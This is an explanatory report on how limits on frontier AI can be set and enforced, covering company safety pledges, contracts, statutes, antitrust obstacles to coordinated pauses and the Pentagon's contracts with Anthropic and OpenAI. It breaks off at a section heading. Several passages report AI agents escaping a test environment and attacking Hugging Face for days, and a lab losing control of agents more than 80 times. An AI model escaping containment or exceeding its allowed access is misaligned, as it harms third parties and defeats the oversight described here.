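# Enforceable limits on frontier AI: who sets them, who enforces them, and which legal basis holds

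## The three questions and the legal forms a limit can take

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the few companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A limit on frontier AI is a rule that forbids or sets conditions on the training, release or use of such a model. Some limits are public promises by companies, while others are written into contracts, corporate charters, regulations or statutes. The form of a limit determines who can change it and who can enforce it.

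A limit can apply to a model's training, release or use. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes an outside supervisor with the power to halt any training run above a stated amount of computing power. According to a source cited in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI in June 2026 to release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and the department broke with the company over this in February 2026.

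Three questions apply to each of these: who sets the limit, who enforces it, and which legal instrument contains it. Daniel Castro raised the first during the Pentagon dispute when he asked whether the executive branch, private vendors or Congress should set the guardrails for military AI, in an argument summarised in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* (2026). Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out that legislatures and international forums were producing few binding rules, while the most consequential decisions about AI's uses were coming out of contract negotiations. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but inadequate.

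The answer to one of the three questions does not determine the answers to the other two. For example, a company can write a limit that only a court can enforce, and a legislature can pass one without giving anyone the right to sue over it.

### One rule in six instruments

A company's policy and an act of Congress could use identical wording to bar the sale of a new model until outside evaluators have finished testing it, but almost everything else about the two rules would differ.

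As company policy, the rule is a promise that the company alone can change, at any time and for any reason. It applies only to the company's own staff, whom managers can discipline. An outsider generally has no legal case if the company breaks the promise. The one exception is when a company tells customers or investors that it follows a policy it is ignoring, in which case a consumer-protection agency or the investors may be able to sue over the false statement. Even then, the company can protect itself by changing the policy openly. The company also decides what the policy covers. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, its published "constitution" for the behaviour of its Claude models does not govern military deployments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance instruments, rates voluntary commitments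 as the weakest in design, partly because there is no forum where laboratories must justify their safety decisions.

A joint promise by several companies has the same legal standing. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump, who called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and have a board committee read the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes these steps as voluntary and quotes a line in the accord about perhaps turning them into law "over time". In December, officials and signatories agreed on dates, including 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditor, according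 to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make a broken promise easier to spot, but they don't allow anyone to enforce it in court.

A contract binds only its parties, and both must agree to any change. If the testing rule were in a contract between a laboratory and a customer, either could sue the other over a breach. A member of the public usually could not, unless the parties had clearly meant the contract to benefit that person. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that each US federal purchasing route divides rights and leverage differently, and that the most common one treats AI as ordinary commercial software, sold on commercial terms. The government can normally end a contract for its own convenience, without accusing the supplier of a breach.

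A corporate charter is the founding document that a company files with a state, often Delaware. Amending it typically requires a proposal from the board and a vote of the shareholders, and the charter can set stricter requirements. It binds the corporation, its directors and its officers. Shareholders can sue directors who disregard it, and where a charity is involved the state's attorney general can intervene, but customers and the general public can't do either. Corporate documents can also give one holder a veto, as with the "golden share" that lets the federal government block some decisions at U.S. Steel.

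An agency rule, or regulation, is a rule that a government agency writes under powers that a statute gave it. In the United States the agency usually has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons, and it has to go through much the same steps to repeal the rule. The rule binds every company within its scope, including those that opposed it. The agency enforces it, companies can ask a court to strike it down, and outsiders with a concrete injury can sometimes challenge a repeal. (A president who can dismiss the agency's heads may change how they apply the rule without touching its text.)

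An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind a private company only where the president already has some legal power over that company. Most orders include a clause saying they create no rights that private parties can enforce, though a company can challenge what an agency does under one. The president or a successor can revoke an order with a signature. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 order that had required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government (AFP, 2026). The AI order he signed in June 2026 does not compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

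A statute is a law that a legislature passes. To change a federal statute, both chambers of Congress must agree and the president must sign, or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto. A statute binds everyone it covers, and Congress can write it to bind the executive branch as well. Some statutes leave enforcement to an agency or an attorney general, while others let injured people sue. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, is a comparable binding law that requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

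A limit can also move from one legal form to another. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. This supervision later became statutory. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that AI supervision will also begin with contracts and move to law. Contracts alone may not be enough, because a laboratory facing a costly stop could withdraw from a contract, restructure, or move the work to a country where the contract doesn't apply.

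### Damages, fines and injunctions

The value of a right to sue depends on what the court can order. Damages are money that a wrongdoer pays to the person it harmed. They come after the harm, and someone must prove a loss. A fine goes to the state and needs no identifiable victim, but the statute often caps it, and a large company may choose to pay a capped fine and continue the conduct. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge can grant one before any harm occurs, usually on evidence that harm is likely and that money could not repair it later. Anyone who disobeys risks punishment for contempt of court.

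Damages also deter a company only if it could pay them. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to be worth suing, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers are in that position. That is somewhat reassuring about ordinary accidents, but less so about a catastrophe whose cost exceeds the value of the company, and it doesn't help people who would have needed the harm prevented. To stop a model from spreading, an injunction must come before the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. After that, anyone can copy them, and no court order can recall every copy.

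A limit also depends on whether its enforcer acts. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concern for years. It never used the strongest one, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues draw the strict lesson from such cases that the authority to stop something is only a claim until someone has used or tested it.

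### Why a sincere promise can fail

Suppose a firm promises to wait for the outside evaluators, and the promise earns it $100 million a year from cautious customers who pay for the reassurance. Breaking the promise once, to beat a rival to market, would bring in $600 million but end that yearly income permanently.

A patient firm might value each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's. Future income of $100 million a year is then worth 90 + 81 + 72.9 and so on, in millions, which adds up to $900 million. That is more than the $600 million the firm would gain by breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise. If a competitor then threatens to overtake it, or cash runs short, the firm might value each year's income at only 80 percent of the previous year's. The same income is now worth $400 million, so the firm gains more by breaking the promise, even if it made the promise sincerely.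 With yearly income R, discount factor d and one-time gain G, the promise holds only while R × d/(1 − d) is greater than G.

A $300 million fine that was certain to be collected would give the firm a reason to keep its promise again, because breaking it would net $300 million and keeping it $400 million. But if the firm sees only an even chance that anyone will collect, the expected fine is $150 million, so breaking the promise is again more profitable, at $450 million. The firm's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks enforcement is, even when the text of the rule stays the same.

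Economists call this the problem of credible commitment. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied it in the finances of the English Crown. They argued that a ruler can make a promise believable by building a record of responsible behaviour, which they had very seldom seen succeed, or by accepting rules that leave no room for breaking the promise. Reputation restrains a ruler who expects to need lenders again, but a ruler whose survival is at stake, typically in a war, gives little weight to the future and takes the money now. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal, then another. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and did not repay the loan until 1628.

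After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of its loans and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to 3 percent by the 1730s. North and Weingast interpret both changes as evidence that lenders trusted the new constraints.

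Historians dispute how much the Revolution achieved. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (Cox, 2012) summarises the critics' case that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates did not improve sharply afterwards, then credits a different set of constitutional reforms. The critics have a point about rates. The Crown had paid between 6 and 30 percent on small short-term loans before 1688, so 14 percent was not clearly an improvement. The jump in how much people would lend is stronger evidence of the Revolution's effect. Whenever the reforms came, a rule that one party can revise alone is worth less to everyone else than the same rule would be if revising it required someone else's consent.

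*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI companies. They may sincerely intend to put safety first, but given what shareholders and competitors demand, they cannot credibly promise it without outside enforcement. Unlike the Stuarts, however, a company is subject to courts it doesn't control, so it can make a promise more credible by signing an enforceable agreement. A government's promise about its own conduct is a harder case, and closer to North and Weingast's.

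A signed agreement also leaves gaps, because no contract covers everything. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long supply contract. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention ash. The mine may be within its rights to send high-ash coal, and it can charge a high price to switch because the plant has no other cheap supplier. Hart calls the power to decide what a contract leaves open the residual control right, and he identifies it with ownership. The plant could have held that right by buying the mine beforehand, but a mine manager who needed the plant's permission would then have less reason to think up improvements.

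AI contracts leave out a lot because neither side knows what next year's models will be able to do. If the contract permits "any lawful use", the government decides about lawful uses that nobody foresaw. If it incorporates a usage policy that the company may update, the company decides about those uses. The second arrangement worries military planners, and *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the risk that a supplier's policies, updates or withdrawal of service could limit what a state's armed forces can do.

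Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a well-known challenge to Hart's theory. They argued, roughly, that parties who can foresee what each outcome would be worth to them can design a contract that gives them reason to tell the truth later about what happened, even if they can't describe the outcomes in advance. According to VoxEU, that argument turned Hart's own research in a new direction. The challenge probably matters less for frontier AI, where even the stakes are hard to foresee.

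Parties can also agree beforehand that control will change hands when something measurable happens. Hart cites a study of venture capital deals in which investors could gain control of the board if a start-up's earnings fell below a set level. Similarly, a limit on AI could give an outsider the power to stop a release if the agreed tests were unfinished. Someone would still have to define "finished" and check it, so the parties would be arguing partly about the measurement.

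### Regulator, customer and rival

Governments have their own reasons to break a limit. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude, and in June the White House wanted tighter control over who received GPT-5.6. Each position put the government at odds with a company for a different reason, though the two are compatible if the aim is for the government to make these decisions.

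As a customer, a military wants products that do what it needs. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) does not defend the Pentagon, but accepts that this is reasonable, noting that the department buys tanks and grenades without ethical guard rails. According to a Pentagon memorandum quoted by the University of Oxford, moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as people intend. A government can also use its buying power to do some of what a regulator does. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a government that chooses which vendors may help build the systems it will depend on, and on what terms.

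The same government can own part of the industry. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* attributes that count to the Cato Institute, a think tank. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven compares the state to a referee with a stake in the teams. If the government owned shares in one AI laboratory and not in another, it would have a financial interest in the second one's failure, and so would be its rival as well as its regulator. OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation. Under the proposal, the government would hold similar stakes in other American AI companies. This would reduce the favouritism, but the government would still profit from the industry it regulates. One official can even hold both roles. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that Commerce Secretary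 Howard Lutnick had been discussing how to hold such equity, and that Trump then put him in charge of the export controls on Anthropic's newest models.

Companies are no more consistent. A firm can favour strict limits on how its customers use a model but loose limits on which models it may train. It can also want a rule to bind its competitors because it would rather not follow that rule alone.

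### Five tests

Five tests apply to any limit, whichever instrument it sits in.

1. Who can rewrite the limit? The thing to look for is whether the party under the limit can change it alone, and if not, whose consent it needs.
2. Who can enforce it, and with what remedy? This means a person or body with the legal right to act, and the damages, fine, termination of contract or injunction that they could obtain.
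3. Does the remedy arrive before the harm? An injunction can. Damages can't, although the prospect of paying them may influence a decision beforehand.
4. What happens when the company wants out? It might edit a policy, withdraw from a contract, ask shareholders to amend a charter, pay a fine and carry on, or lobby for a weaker law.
5. What happens when the government wants out? It might revoke an order, cancel a contract, replace the people who enforce a rule, or leave a statute in place and not enforce it.

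## Companies' own safety commitments and the attempt to slow down together

In July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had made eight voluntary commitments about AI safety. They promised, for example, to let outside experts test new models before release, to guard model weights against theft and to publish what each model could and could not do. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The commitments had no deadlines or penalties, and those about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market.

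*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit only for conduct that a company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. A zero means that an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept its promise. The company may still have guarded its weights, since a careful company may prefer to keep its security arrangements private.

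At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies (not quite the same 16) made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework listing the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each would also name the level of risk it considered intolerable and, in the extreme case, would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. On paper this limited training as well as release, but each company chose its own thresholds and decided for itself whether a model had crossed them.

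### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

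The 2023 text of Anthropic's promise allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI recklessly. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

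Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, which include a safety roadmap and external review of its risk reports. Anthropic will publish those reports every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). The company still promises to delay a dangerous model, but only while it believes it has a "significant lead" over its rivals, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios.

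That promise tends to expire by itself, because a company that delays while its rivals keep working loses its lead. If Anthropic were four months ahead, the promise would delay it by about four months, and if it were behind, not at all. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead.

Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could backfire. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its warning that if one developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the new system avoided binding the company in advance, as Semafor reported. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost cites, Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

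Some critics accepted much of this but still disliked the result. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told TIME he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A fixed threshold under the old policy could have provided that warning.

Anthropic is probably right that pausing alone would have done little to slow anyone else, but this was just as true in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026, however, rivals and governments had not followed as it had hoped, and it had more to lose by waiting for them. A promise to pause is useful only if it holds in those conditions. Nobody outside the company could contest the decision, and because Anthropic announced it openly, it would be hard to call it deceptive. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between then and 26 May 2026.

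Anthropic still paused some of its training after dropping the promise, as *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that a breach by his company's agents in July forced it to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So companies do sometimes pause without a rule requiring it, but they can also resume whenever they like.

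OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written their own exceptions for competition before Anthropic's change. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was vaguer. The company described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

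Any one of these exceptions is easy to defend, since a company achieves little by withholding a dangerous model when a rival has already released one that poses the same danger. But because the companies are all rivals, one company's decision to loosen its safeguards can give another grounds to do the same, which gives the least careful company some influence over the limits at all the others.

### How a voluntary promise can acquire legal force

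Breaking a promise can also count as deceiving the people who relied on it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and most states have similar laws. The FTC used this power to enforce privacy promises long before anyone applied it to AI. In 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its own assurances to users, and Facebook settled by accepting a binding order. The order turned a voluntary promise into an enforceable limit, but eight years passed before Facebook agreed, in 2019, to pay $5 billion for violating it.

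California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, tried a similar approach when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested models in secure environments under constant watch, and that it broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

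Bonta is suing OpenAI under a state law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and for public nuisance, which means conduct that endangers the public at large. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory had found, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it had produced since July.

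At the start of December the case was less than three weeks old, so it shows only that a state is willing to bring one. If Bonta wins an injunction, a court could supervise how OpenAI tests its models, which no company promise has ever allowed. Other states had already sued OpenAI, starting with Florida on 1 June (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), but Florida's case is about harm to ChatGPT's users rather than limits on training.

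A company that writes its own safety framework may later be able to use ambiguous wording to defend itself. In February 2026, after a California law had made such frameworks binding, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

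Investors have a similar legal route, because US securities law forbids companies to mislead them about anything a reasonable investor would consider important. A company that sells shares to the public must also describe its risks in formal filings. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public by mid-2026. In a typical fraud suit, investors would have to show that the company knew a statement was false, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and that they lost money as a result. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on vague expressions of good intent, such as "we take safety seriously", so it would be much easier to sue over a specific statement such as "we ran these tests before release".

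The closest precedents are two small cases from March 2024, when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, announced penalties totalling $400,000 against two investment advisers that had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. Neither case involved a promise to hold back a dangerous model. If investors won damages, the money would go to them, not to the people the company's model had hurt.

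Laws against deception may also lead cautious companies to promise less, because they punish false statements rather than dangerous acts. Bonta's nuisance claim avoids this problem because it depends on whether a company endangered the public, not on what it promised.

### What the laboratories promised in September 2026

The July attack made laboratory leaders more willing to talk about slowing down. That month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), many executives agreed by early September and were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint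 on the whole field.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would give independent evaluators permanent access to its systems. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government involvement where necessary. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

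*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* reproduces Altman's post from the same day, which called independent evaluators with "employee-like access" a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would be a much weaker limit than slowing research, because a laboratory can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

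Amodei and Altman had both said that the industry should slow down. They promised access, but neither had agreed to train anything more slowly.

Anthropic has carried out much of its promise. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public. Other evaluators have more restrictive terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one part of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

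Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the negotiations over these terms, according to a person familiar with them. The company still chooses its own evaluators.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, with four organisations and narrower terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems might deceive their developers, will have six people inside the company for four months. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). METR's first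 assessment will cover OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI itself called the scope "less expansive" than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

Critics compared the assessors' access with an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for this kind of evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more staff and that it expected to deepen the arrangements.

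Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as support for the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September, and did not mention the pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy. It requires an outside auditor or evaluator but, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Altman made his pledge in a social media post, and an evaluator who gets less access than he described has no obvious way to demand the rest.

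### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step of Amodei's plan. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which means weighing their benefits against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means condemning them without considering the justification. An agreement among rivals to limit what they produce is a standard example. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) observes that a coordinated pause is, in form, such an agreement.

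The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause work on it, and that others should then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement. A formal pact to pause together is much riskier for the signatories. A middle option is for each laboratory to sign a separate contract with a common auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a pact, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

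A pause that rivals would trust also looks like a cartel. It needs firm commitments, inspections and some consequence for cheating, and a plaintiff could use each of these as evidence of an illegal agreement. A purely voluntary pause is safer in court but has a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with existential risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months. No laboratory paused, although tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

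Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. When an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before the courts had settled the question, and a losing defendant pays three times the damage it caused. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the fear of such suits can also discourage joint safety testing and information sharing.

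Several kinds of government clearance could reduce the risk:

- The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. They could say when they would assess a safety pause under the rule of reason.
- Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. Neither a letter nor guidance would stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.
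- Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would do.
- Congress could require developers to stop when a model crosses a stated threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys a legal command is not conspiring with its rivals, but also the least likely in the near term.

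The government used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the covid pandemic. Using it for a pause would stretch that precedent, because the covid agreement was meant to get more goods to the people who needed them, and a pause would hold products back. An agreement to pause would also depend on a president who wanted it, and the government could end it later.

A closer parallel is a European Commission decision, published in 2000, that allowed most of Europe's washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least energy-efficient models. The Commission judged that the savings for buyers and the environment outweighed the loss of choice. It could estimate how much electricity those machines wasted, but nobody can estimate the benefit of an AI pause nearly as confidently.

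Even with legal clearance, a company would have to believe that its rivals would stop before stopping itself. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. One critic told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and that Musk in particular would never agree to one.

### Publication, then a contract, then a law

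Rosenbacke and colleagues propose first steps that a laboratory could take without waiting for rivals or slowing development. It would publish who inside it has the power to stop a model, and record each important decision and the name of the person responsible for it. It would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. Before each major step, it would state in advance which checks it must finish.

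Next, a contract would give an outside supervisor the legal power to halt the training, release or use of a model. The supervisor's team would work inside the laboratory with an employee's access, much as METR now does at Anthropic. But a common fund would pay the team, so that no laboratory could punish an unwelcome finding by cutting its budget. A concern would go to a senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. If none of them resolved it, the supervisor could block a very large training run, the release of a model above a set capability level, or a plan to let agents operate outside a test environment. The laboratory could not dismiss the person who held this power.

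Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a laboratory could escape a contract by withdrawing, restructuring or relocating, so a law with licences, compulsory reporting and sanctions would follow the contract.

Withdrawal is the easiest of these to restrict by contract. The contract could require a year's notice and forbid a laboratory from leaving while a stop was in force. If the laboratory left anyway, the supervisor would have to ask a court for an injunction, and the laboratory might finish its training run or release the model before a judge ruled. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make supervision a condition of doing business. Cloud providers have the most direct leverage, since a laboratory that rents its computers from them can't train if they refuse service. They have much less leverage over Google, which runs its own data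 centres.

Restructuring is harder to foresee. A contract can bind subsidiaries and any company that acquires the model weights, but a determined lawyer may find an arrangement the drafters missed. If a laboratory tries to relocate, a contract would probably control training better than release, because the laboratory can't quickly move a training run that needs an enormous data centre but can easily copy a finished model to another country.

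The proposal also raises a problem under competition law. To avoid penalising the first laboratory to sign, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops take effect only once a set number of laboratories have joined, as with a treaty. This would make the contract fairer, but also make it look more like an agreement among rivals to restrict output. If cloud providers and insurers jointly refused to deal with laboratories that stayed out, they too might face a claim, for an illegal boycott.

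A statute would solve several of these problems. Laboratories could not withdraw from it, and complying with it would not be a conspiracy. They could still move to countries without a similar law, and someone in government would have to be willing to enforce the statute. So far the laboratories have not even bound themselves by contract. METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced that any outsider can stop a training run.

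## The Pentagon's AI contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic used contract terms to limit how the US military could use its models. After Anthropic refused to remove those limits in early 2026, OpenAI signed a contract with different wording. OpenAI has published parts of its terms, and Anthropic's lawsuit against the government made much of the negotiation public. Outsiders can therefore compare what each set of terms would have prevented and what either company could have done about a breach.

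### The July 2025 agreements

In July 2025, the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). The government can commit far less than that maximum. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reports that the office initially set aside $1.9 million for OpenAI. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists OpenAI's agreement as worth up to $1,999,999. If Anthropic's agreement was similar, losing it would have hurt the company less than losing later government business.

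Anthropic described its award as a two-year prototype "other transaction agreement". Congress lets some agencies use such agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules, mainly for research and prototypes. The parties negotiate most of the terms, including what happens in a dispute.

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing the government. Besides supplying software, all four companies promised to brief the military on where AI was heading and to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products.

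Claude was already on the military's classified networks through Palantir, a defence software company that had built it into its own products. Companies that supplied Claude to the military this way had to accept Anthropic's usage policy. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit, describes that policy. By January 2026 it was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human. Both prohibitions were in force when the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance.

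The court also found that the policy was a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the military used Claude.

### How the talks collapsed

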